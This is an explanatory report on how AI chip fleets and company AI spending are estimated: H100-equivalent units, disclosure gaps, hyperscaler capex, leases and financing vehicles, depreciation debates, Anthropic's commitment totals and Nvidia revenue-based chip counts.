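# How Reliable Are Estimates of AI Chip Fleets and Company AI Spending Data?

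## What a fleet estimate counts and what companies disclose

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built to perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many at a time. Developers use them to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models to answer users (inference). Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium and Huawei designs Ascend. A company's AI chip fleet is all the AI chips it owns or can use. Companies seldom publish the size of their fleets and almost never the mix of chips in them, so most fleet numbers in news reports, forecasts and policy papers are estimates. Outside analysts derive them from chipmakers' revenue, factory output, electric power and scattered remarks by executives.

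The numbers matter because access to chips limits both the models a developer can train and the users it can serve. Chips and computing time take 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that is the source of many public figures on this subject. The numbers also matter to governments. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and nobody can judge whether the restrictions work without some idea of how many chips China has.

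The mix of chips in a fleet matters as much as its size, because chips differ so much in speed. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* include an estimate that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024, along with about 325,000 H20s, a slower chip designed to fit US export rules. Adding the H20s to the H100s and H200s raises the number of chips sold that quarter by nearly half, but raises their total rated computing speed by only about 7%.

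### H100-equivalents

Analysts get round this by converting every chip into a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) of a chip is its rated computing speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses peak 8-bit operations per second as the rating, 8-bit being a compact number format that is now common in inference and in training at the major labs. The H100's rating, in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, is 1,979 trillion such operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 has a rating of 1,299 trillion. So one Trainium2 is worth

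1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.66 H100e.

A fleet's total in H100e is the number of chips of each model times that model's ratio, summed across models. A fleet of 100,000 H100s and 100,000 Trainium2s comes to about 166,000 H100e. Dividing an H100e figure by a model's ratio gives the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held around 500,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, which works out to roughly 760,000 chips. About 220,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 H100e each, would provide the same total.

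According to Epoch, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, and the chips sold by then also came to roughly 20 million H100e. These totals make it easier to confuse chips with H100e, but they match only because the average chip in the count happens to be about as fast as an H100.

The choice of the 8-bit format seldom changes a chip's H100e rating much, since on most chips halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. The bigger weakness of H100e is that it measures only arithmetic speed. A chip running a large model also has to fetch the model's numbers from memory and exchange intermediate results with neighbouring chips over a network, and its arithmetic units sit idle when the data arrive late.

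*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li (November 2026), compares the rated 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold with an estimate of their capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. Rated capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com explained in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's, accounted for about 73% of the world's capacity on this measure but only 50% of its rated speed. Those shares imply that a unit of Blackwell's rated speed provides about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity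 as a unit of rated speed in the rest of the fleet. However, Li's index is also a calculation, and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, one Blackwell chip, the GB300, delivered about half the throughput that the index implied.

Utilisation is another gap, since few chips run at their rated speed for long. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives clients both the peak speed of each fleet and an "effective" speed in its *Accelerator Industry Model*. The effective speed is based on the fraction of the peak that each kind of chip reaches in training. The firm also runs an open benchmark, described in its *About InferenceX*, that measures how fast chips serve models.

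H100e works well enough for adding up the world's stock of AI chips or following one company whose mix of chips changes slowly. It is a poor guide to which of two companies can serve more users if one runs mostly Blackwell chips and the other mostly older ones.

### Sold, owned, operational and used compute

An estimate of computing capacity, which the industry calls "compute", can refer to any of four quantities. Sold compute is what chip sellers have delivered. Owned compute is what a particular company holds. Operational compute is the chips installed and switched on in data centres. Used compute is what a given AI developer has available, whether it owns or rents the chips.

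Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion to the sales database, mostly counts a chip once the seller books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, so the chip can take some time to reach its owner and weeks or months more to start running. The estimate excludes unsold chips in Nvidia's inventory.

Nobody publishes a world total for chips that are switched on. Epoch approximates one by using the sales total from an earlier date. Sellers had recorded sales of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure drops to about 12 million.

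The operational total therefore depends on the assumed deployment lag, and there is little evidence for any particular lag. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), said installation took about three months, and by late that year it said "within weeks." But CoreWeave counts from when the hardware reaches it, while Nvidia can record revenue earlier, when the chips go to the server assembler, so the full lag is probably somewhat longer than CoreWeave's figures suggest.

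An article could report Google's compute as about 5 million or 1.6 million H100e, depending on whether it counts the chips Google owns or those used by its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If chips take a quarter to install, about 4 million of that was running. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as the recommendation systems that choose content and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates DeepMind's own use at about 1.6 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million, meaning the estimator puts a 90% chance on the true value lying in that range.

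OpenAI, by contrast, owns very little hardware and rents about 1.7 million H100e, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a ranking of owners leaves it out almost entirely. Rentals can also shift compute between developers without moving any chips. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The deal changed how much compute each company could use, but not how much xAI owned.

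Even careful writers sometimes confuse the four. Epoch AI gives Nvidia over 66% of the AI computing capacity "in use", but the figure comes from the sales database, which counts delivered chips whether or not they have been installed.

### What is public and what is not

Companies do publish a good deal that bears on fleets:

- Chipmakers report revenue by line of business. Nvidia's data centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products, in the table that Epoch AI compiled. Nvidia does not consistently split this by chip model. Google and Amazon do not report revenue from their own chips separately at all, as Mint's *After a year of blistering growth, AI chip makers get ready* noted.
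- The hyperscalers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and usually Oracle), report total capital expenditure every quarter. That is money spent on long-lived assets of every kind, so AI chips are only a part of it.
- Executives now and then give a count of chips. Nvidia has done so for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and for Blackwell. After Amazon disclosed volumes for Trainium2, Epoch AI cut its own estimate from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million.
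- Some companies state their capacity in electric power. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025, and it is the only leading developer to have published such a series.
- Companies announce large deals, often in gigawatts as well. In AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) the chipmaker said that Anthropic would deploy "up to 2 gigawatts" of its MI455X chips. This is unusually specific, since it names the model, but it is a purchase commitment. It belongs in none of the four totals until AMD delivers the chips.

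Companies almost never disclose how many chips of each model, such as H100s, B200s or TPUs, they have on a given date. They also don't disclose the prices they pay or how they divide their chips between their own AI lab, their cloud customers and their older products. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore uses power and spending as stand-ins for developers' chips. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts is about the best disclosure any developer has made, but Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI at that date still runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. A gigawatt of older chips does much less computation than a gigawatt of new ones, and OpenAI has not published its mix.

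Developers who give their models away don't disclose much more about their hardware. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, examined the site's 4,000 most downloaded models as of May 2026. Among notable labs, it found that only China's Zhipu AI documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The press had widely reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also trained on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek's own documentation does not mention it.

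Companies seldom explain why they don't publish chip counts by model, but competition is a likely reason. A breakdown would help a rival work out what a company can train next. SemiAnalysis markets its data to hyperscalers as a way to learn how many accelerators each rival deploys, so the information evidently has commercial value. Bargaining is probably another motive. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all buy from Nvidia while developing their own chips, and a published breakdown would show Nvidia how much each still depends on it. No rule requires such a breakdown either. US securities rules require listed companies to report their capital spending and the broad classes of property they own, which is far less detailed than a count of processors by model.

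### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI, founded in 2021, is the main open source of AI chip estimates. It publishes its databases free under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and it posts the code behind its models. It lists its outside funders and also sells custom research and advice. Its sales data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most of its sales estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom, or 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. It is most confident about Nvidia, which reports the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that old chips are now a small part of the fast-growing total.

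SemiAnalysis provides more detail but is less open. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 chip vendors and more than 60 buyers, with a forecast to 2030, and subscribers receive it as an Excel workbook. (HBM, high-bandwidth memory, is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.) The firm estimates output from factory orders, tracks actual shipments separately, and then reconciles the two. Its customers include hyperscalers, chip suppliers and investors, so some of the companies in the data also pay for it. A newsletter subscription does not include the model, so readers who see only the results published there cannot check the workbook behind them.

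Omdia, a technology research firm, also sells its shipment estimates, and its chip counts reach the public mainly when newspapers quote them. Jon Peddie Research, a smaller research firm, publishes a quarterly report on AI processors, announced in *JPR's Q2'26 AIP Quarterly Update report cited* (2026). Analysts at investment banks write for investors and mostly forecast dollar amounts. Goldman Sachs, for example, expected Nvidia to sell $383 billion of GPUs and other hardware in calendar 2026, and anyone who wants a chip count has to convert that figure.

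Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a free index from the venture capital firm Air Street, tracks, among other things, how often published AI research cites each kind of chip. Nvidia's chips make up about 91% of the projected citations for 2026, far above Nvidia's two-thirds share of rated capacity. Google uses most of its TPUs itself, and citations are a better guide to which chips open research uses than to who has the most compute.

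The estimators do not work independently. Epoch AI says it relies significantly on analysts' publicly available research, so when a free estimate and a paid one agree, both may draw on the same source.

### The world total and the largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five US companies held 71% of that total, up from 63% in early 2024. The table shows the main holdings, which are based on chips sold and so include chips that were not yet running.

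| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies together | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | between 4 and 5 million | about 23% |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from an article on Epoch's data that longform.social reposted. The article needs some caution because it describes Amazon's fleet as roughly half AMD chips, whereas Epoch says Nvidia supplied most of the compute at every hyperscaler except Google. The totals look sound, since the five companies' holdings add up to a little over 14 million H100e, or 71% of 20 million. The row for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power they rent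 abroad. The last row is the remainder, which includes neoclouds, xAI, research laboratories, firms that buy their own chips, and government-backed data centre projects.

These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI launched its sales database in January 2026 with a world total of more than 15 million H100e, and by May it gave a figure of 20 million. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch. Its *Data Insights* estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026. That is a tenth of everything the industry had sold up to the end of 2025.

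## What company AI spending figures include and leave out

The largest technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and hardware in 2026, according to the Reuters count in CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Hyperscalers are accountable to securities regulators for their capital expenditure (capex) totals, so these are more reliable than almost any estimate of chip fleets. But the totals also include land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and Amazon's include warehouses.

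Estimating the number of chips a company has from its total spending requires three figures: the share spent on AI, the share of that AI spending that buys servers rather than buildings, and the cost per chip. Companies disclose parts of the second and almost nothing about the other two. The total can also leave out chips that a company uses but someone else bought.

### What the five totals contain

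Microsoft gives the most useful breakdown. It spent $45.2 billion in July to September 2026, 30% more than a year earlier. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that about three-quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (ordinary processors), according to 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The share had been about 66% in the previous three quarters and half in July to September 2025, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

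That shift matters more than the growth in total spending. Short-lived assets made up half of the $34.9 billion Microsoft spent in the same quarter of 2025, or about $17.5 billion, and three-quarters of the $45.2 billion it spent in the 2026 quarter, or about $33.9 billion. Spending on them nearly doubled while the total rose by less than a third. An analyst who applied the old 50% share to the 2026 total would have missed a third of the spending on short-lived assets.

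Short-lived assets include more than AI chips, though. In 2025 they also included replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. Hood's 2026 figure includes higher prices for memory and storage, so not all of the increase is for extra hardware. The remaining quarter goes on long-lived assets, such as buildings and leases of large data centre sites, which Microsoft expects to use for 15 years or more.

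Alphabet's capex for the same three months was $51.4 billion, more than double the year-earlier figure (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet has kept its full-year 2026 forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). On its calls about 2025 results, the company said roughly 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Microsoft counts at least some networking equipment as short-lived, so the two companies' splits aren't exactly comparable.

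Alphabet's capex also leaves out the complete TPU systems it now sells to customers, because goods for sale count as inventory. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026, and the company did not explain the increase. If most of the increase is TPU systems, Google was holding around $10 billion of AI hardware that belongs in neither its capex nor its fleet.

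Amazon spends the most of the five, about $130 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI notes that a large minority of its capex goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Amazon also buys large numbers of its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Epoch finds the capex of Microsoft and Meta easier to interpret because both rely mainly on Nvidia. Meta's $72 billion of spending in 2025 paid for data centres, ordinary servers and its own MTIA chips as well as GPUs.

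Oracle's capex was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's. Oracle told analysts that the "vast majority" went to equipment, because it leases its sites. A dollar of its capex therefore probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's, and Epoch allows for this when it divides Nvidia's sales among customers.

| Company | Capex and period | Treatment of leases | Mixed in with AI chips |
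|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion, July–September 2026 | Includes finance leases in full | CPUs, storage, replacement servers, data centre sites |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion, July–September 2026 | Cash purchases only | Buildings, networking, ordinary servers |
| Amazon | About $130 billion, 2025 | Cash purchases only | Warehouses, buildings, ordinary servers |
| Meta | $72 billion, 2025 | Includes repayments on finance leases | Buildings, ordinary servers |
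| Oracle | About $35 billion, year to November 2025 | Excludes site leases | Ordinary servers, but few buildings |

Lists of "AI capex" by company usually don't show these differences, and some are wrong. In May 2026, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put 2025 AI and cloud capex at $80 billion each for Microsoft and Amazon, $75 billion for Google and $50 billion for Oracle. The Oracle figure can't be right, since the company's total capex for the year to November 2025 was about $35 billion. The Google and Microsoft figures look like old plans. Alphabet began 2025 expecting to spend about $75 billion in total, and Microsoft had announced about $80 billion for the fiscal year ending June 2025.

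### Payment, delivery and use

A company can receive a server in one quarter, pay for it in the next and switch it on in the one after. In the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported headline capex of $34.9 billion but paid only $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases accounted for $11.1 billion of the difference, and most of the other $4.4 billion came from the delay between receiving goods and paying for them. Alphabet's headline figure is cash paid, so a chart of both companies' headline figures compares Microsoft's deliveries and leases with Alphabet's payments.

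Leases also make the total jump, because a finance lease enters the accounts all at once, when the landlord hands over the site. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion for the quarter to September 2026 but reported almost $5 billion less. CNA reported that Jonathan Neilson, Microsoft's vice president of investor relations, attributed the gap to late deliveries of capacity from third parties. Because he also said the company's spending plans had not changed, the shortfall is not evidence that Microsoft wanted fewer chips.

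Companies pay for buildings before chips, often by a year or more, so this year's capex pays partly for buildings that will hold next year's chips. Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Microsoft's share of spending on short-lived assets is growing, as one would expect if it is filling buildings it began earlier, and the share could fall again when it starts the next round of construction. Installing the chips then adds a deployment lag of about a quarter.

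### Leases, financing vehicles and double counting

A company that rents a data centre or a rack of chips can account for the contract in two ways. If the contract gives the company most of the asset's useful life or value, it is a finance lease, and accountants treat it much like a purchase with borrowed money. Otherwise it is an operating lease, and the rent is a running cost that is not counted in capex. Two companies with identical fleets can therefore report very different capex.

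Financing vehicles take the purchase off the user's hands entirely. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for Anthropic, step by step:

1. Lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal.
2. AI XPV Platform buys the racks for more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive.
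3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

None of the three well-known companies in the deal buys the racks out of its own capex. Broadcom books a sale, Google's chips go into use without Google owning them, and Anthropic pays rent. Separate project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same hardware. They rent the data centres to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. In October 2026 a second, larger vehicle followed, with $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for lease to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report in Fortune. Adding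 up the capex of every hyperscaler would miss all of this hardware.

The first financing also offers rare data on how the cost of a site divides between chips and buildings. The racks cost at most $34.5 million a megawatt, and the five buildings carry about $10.6 million of debt a megawatt ($15.2 billion over 1,428 megawatts). By those figures, the racks account for about 76% of the cost, close to Microsoft's latest share for short-lived assets. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since the vehicle bought more than one gigawatt of racks and the buildings may well have cost more than the debt on them.

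Adding capex to rental spending counts the same hardware twice when one company buys it and another rents it. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, reports its spending on the Colossus data centres as capex. It also rents capacity there to Anthropic, initially for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic reports this rent first as a commitment and later as an operating cost. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors found several of Anthropic's obligations in other companies' disclosures. SpaceX's prospectus covers the Colossus rental, the developer TeraWulf reports a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, and details of the first chip vehicle are spread across four companies' filings. A deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

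Commitments overlap in the same way. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. Some of that money will presumably pay for the capacity that Anthropic has promised to rent from Google. Counting hardware either by who buys it or by who uses it, but not both, avoids counting it twice.

### How many years a chip lasts

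Capex counts what a company spends on assets in the current period, but the company deducts that cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the assets. Each year's deduction is called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation in the quarter to September 2026 was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of its capex. When spending grows this fast, depreciation mostly reflects purchases from earlier years, so it is a poor measure of current spending.

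Profit depends heavily on how long a company assumes its chips will last. A $40,000 chip costs about $6,700 a year when depreciated over six years and about $13,300 a year over three. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

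In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big buyers of AI chips of overstating their profits by depreciating the chips too slowly. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that older ones have a useful life of only two to three years, and he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100s, released in 2020, were still running at high utilisation.

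The disagreement is more about economics than engineering. An old chip can still work well but not be worth its electricity and floor space if a new one does the same job far more cheaply. So far, evidence from the rental market supports Nvidia's side. Many of the chips that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 are H100s, and Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no capacity in 2026 because demand for older GPUs is strong.

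But both pieces of evidence come from a time of shortage, when old chips earn good rent because new ones are scarce. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Burry's argument depends on what old chips will earn once supply catches up, which we can't determine from prices during a shortage.

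The dispute affects estimates of how many chips remain in service, but not of how many chips a given amount of capex buys. A company that replaces old servers reports more capex without necessarily having more chips. If Burry is right, many of the chips that companies bought in 2023 should be leaving service by now, and a running total of past purchases will overstate the fleet by more each year.

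### From $72 billion to a number of chips

Meta's 2025 capex shows how much uncertainty the three factors add. The factors below are illustrative, since Meta publishes none of them.

- The AI share is 60% to 85%. Meta also needs ordinary servers and storage for its social networks, and the boundary is blurred because its systems for choosing posts and advertisements run partly on AI chips.
- The server share is 55% to 70%. Alphabet's 60% falls inside this range, and Microsoft's share has gone from 50% to 75% within a year.
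- The cost per chip is $35,000 to $50,000, including the chip's share of the server and the network. Epoch AI puts racks of Nvidia's GB200 at less than $50,000 per GPU with networking, and assumes $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU for CoreWeave.

The lowest result combines the two low shares with the high price, and the highest result does the reverse:

$72 billion × 0.60 × 0.55 ÷ $50,000 ≈ 475,000 chips

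$72 billion × 0.85 × 0.70 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 1,224,000 chips

So the same audited figure is consistent with anything from about 0.5 million to 1.2 million chips. The AI share and the price each contribute a factor of about 1.4 to the spread, and the server share about 1.3, for a combined factor of about 2.6.

All three factors are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Suppose that each range is a 90% interval, that the three errors are independent, and that each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given ratio. The natural logarithms of the ratios between the top and bottom of each range are about 0.35, 0.24 and 0.36. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.55, so the top of the combined range is about 1.7 times the bottom. This gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 million chips around a central estimate of 0.76 million. This narrower range depends on the errors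 being independent, but an analyst who misjudges what counts as an AI server could easily get both the AI share and the price wrong.

Converting the count to H100e requires guessing the product mix. Epoch AI equates 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with about 250,000 H100e. If Meta bought only Blackwells, 1.2 million would equal about 3 million H100e, more than the 2.3 million Epoch estimates for Meta's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Either the top of the range is too high or Meta spent much of the money on slower chips. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch used Meta's capex to adjust its estimate of Meta's purchases.

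### What SpaceX disclosed and deleted

Companies have to disclose more when they first sell shares to the public, so their prospectuses are a good test of how much fuller disclosure helps. SpaceX's prospectus, filed in May 2026, divides its capex by line of business. According to figures Tunguz compiled, $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion total for 2025 went to AI, $4.2 billion to the Starlink satellite service and $3.8 billion to rockets.

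A separate AI figure removes the most doubtful factor in the Meta calculation. At the same server shares and prices, $12.7 billion corresponds to about 140,000 to 254,000 chips, so the high estimate is 1.8 times the low one, instead of 2.6 times. But the AI segment also includes the social network X, which has its own servers. Outside investors also own part of the Colossus 2 data centre, so SpaceX's capex may not include some of the chips there.

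An earlier draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two clusters of Colossus 2 at $2.7 million a megawatt, but SpaceX deleted the figure before publication, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Reporters at the financial data company PitchBook had seen the figure. PitchBook combined it with Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

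That conclusion is almost certainly wrong, because $2.7 million a megawatt is too low to include chips. PitchBook called the figure roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $10.8 million a megawatt. The debt on Anthropic's five data centre buildings is almost exactly that much per megawatt without racks, and the TPU racks cost about three times as much again. SpaceX's AI capex for 2025 equals about ten months of the rent. The deleted number probably covered construction and power equipment, and because it had no definition, even professional analysts misread it.

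### Why Anthropic's commitments have four different totals

Anthropic's prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, details much of what the company spends and whom it pays. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.4 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Almost none of this spending is capex in the hyperscalers' sense, because Anthropic mostly rents its compute.

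Anthropic named the types of chips it uses (Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs) but did not give the share or gigawatts of each, and it did not divide its Amazon contract by chip. The dollar figures therefore support only rough estimates of the hardware. For example, Broadcom's leases cost about $161.2 billion in rent before interest. At the price of the first financing vehicle, at most $34.5 billion a gigawatt, that would be at least 4.7 gigawatts of TPUs. But later TPUs may cost more or less per gigawatt, and Anthropic has not published the figure needed to check this estimate.

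The public also got several very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend in future.

| Total | Who counted | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, from a confidential draft, September 2026 | Six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune | $417 billion of agreements plus $125–150 billion of reserved later capacity |
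| $782–807 billion | MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | Every deal with a stated amount in the first public prospectus, including ceilings and estimates |
| $895 billion | Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | All commitments with a fixed dollar amount |

The Reuters total in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* is the easiest to reproduce. Google accounts for $111.1 billion, Amazon for $110 billion, Microsoft for $31.4 billion, Broadcom's leases for $161.2 billion, xAI for up to $84.5 billion and AMD for about $20 billion, for a total of $518.2 billion. Anthropic described about 80% of the sum as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom items come to $413.7 billion, or about 80%, so the firm commitments evidently exclude xAI and AMD.

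*Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, published by UA.News, repeats Fortune's range, which starts from $417 billion of agreements. That figure is so close to that firm part that it probably covers the same four contracts. Fortune then added capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031, mostly Google's chips. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then and the Google and Amazon terms begin in April and May 2026.

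The third total is larger for two reasons. Some contracts had grown since the September draft. The ceiling for xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, went from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft minimum went from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The count also included the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, at $44.6 billion and $41.3 billion. MarketWatch reached $807 billion, a figure that mixes commitments with potential spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper figure from nine deals. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carried, counted more than $475 billion from the six agreements for computing capacity alone, and more than $750 billion with the deals to lease chips. Anthropic had left its own total blank in this version of the filing, so each outlet had to add up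 the individual deals.

Anthropic gave the missing total a week later, at about $895 billion. This total is not directly comparable with the $807 billion in Tom's Hardware, because Anthropic left out the reserved Google capacity and the AMD deal, neither of which has a fixed dollar amount. Without those two, the Tom's Hardware list comes to $637 billion, so Anthropic's total includes about $258 billion that outsiders had not found. A few billion of that comes from a bigger Google contract. Much of the rest is probably long leases of data centre sites, since the payments run to 2045 and the chip contracts with stated terms all end by 2036. Adding the open-ended Google and AMD deals to Anthropic's figure would give between $1.04 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

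Even the firmest of these totals is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic will have. Either party can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027, and Nscale bills only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted. Building leases also add to the total but provide no chips.

The amounts due soon are more useful than contract totals. On 10 November Anthropic raised its total commitments to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That $70.7 billion is about four times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware had spread the five largest deals roughly evenly over their terms and got $103 billion a year. A simple average like this can overstate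 spending in the early years of contracts that start small and grow as the hardware arrives.

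## From a chipmaker's revenue to the number of chips sold

Chip numbers are easier to estimate from a chipmaker's revenue than from a buyer's capex, because nearly all of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from AI hardware, and Nvidia reports it every quarter. Analysts therefore tend to start with a chipmaker's revenue and divide it by the price of one chip. The accounts don't give the price or the mix of models sold, and most of the error comes from estimating those two.

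### The calculation

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the revenue method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. It has five steps:

1. Take the chipmaker's revenue for a period and remove whatever did not come from AI chips, such as networking equipment and software.
2. Split the rest among the chip models on sale, using the company's remarks about how much each one brought in.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average selling price, meaning what the chipmaker receives per chip, averaged over all buyers.
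4. Multiply each count by the model's H100e ratio and add up the results.
5. Replace every uncertain input with a range, then repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing a new value from each range every time. This is a Monte Carlo model, and the middle 90% of its results form the 90% interval.

Steps 2 and 3 come down to one formula:

number of chips of a model = AI chip revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average selling price

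In a formula like this, a percentage error in one input causes a similar percentage error in the result. If the price is 25% too high, the count will be 20% too low, even if the revenue figure is exact.

### Nvidia's year to January 2025

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* reports $102.2 billion in compute revenue for the full year, slightly below the $102.3 billion in Epoch's table. Compute revenue excludes most networking equipment but includes some software and cloud services. Epoch assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of it. At 97%, hardware revenue would be about $99.1 billion.

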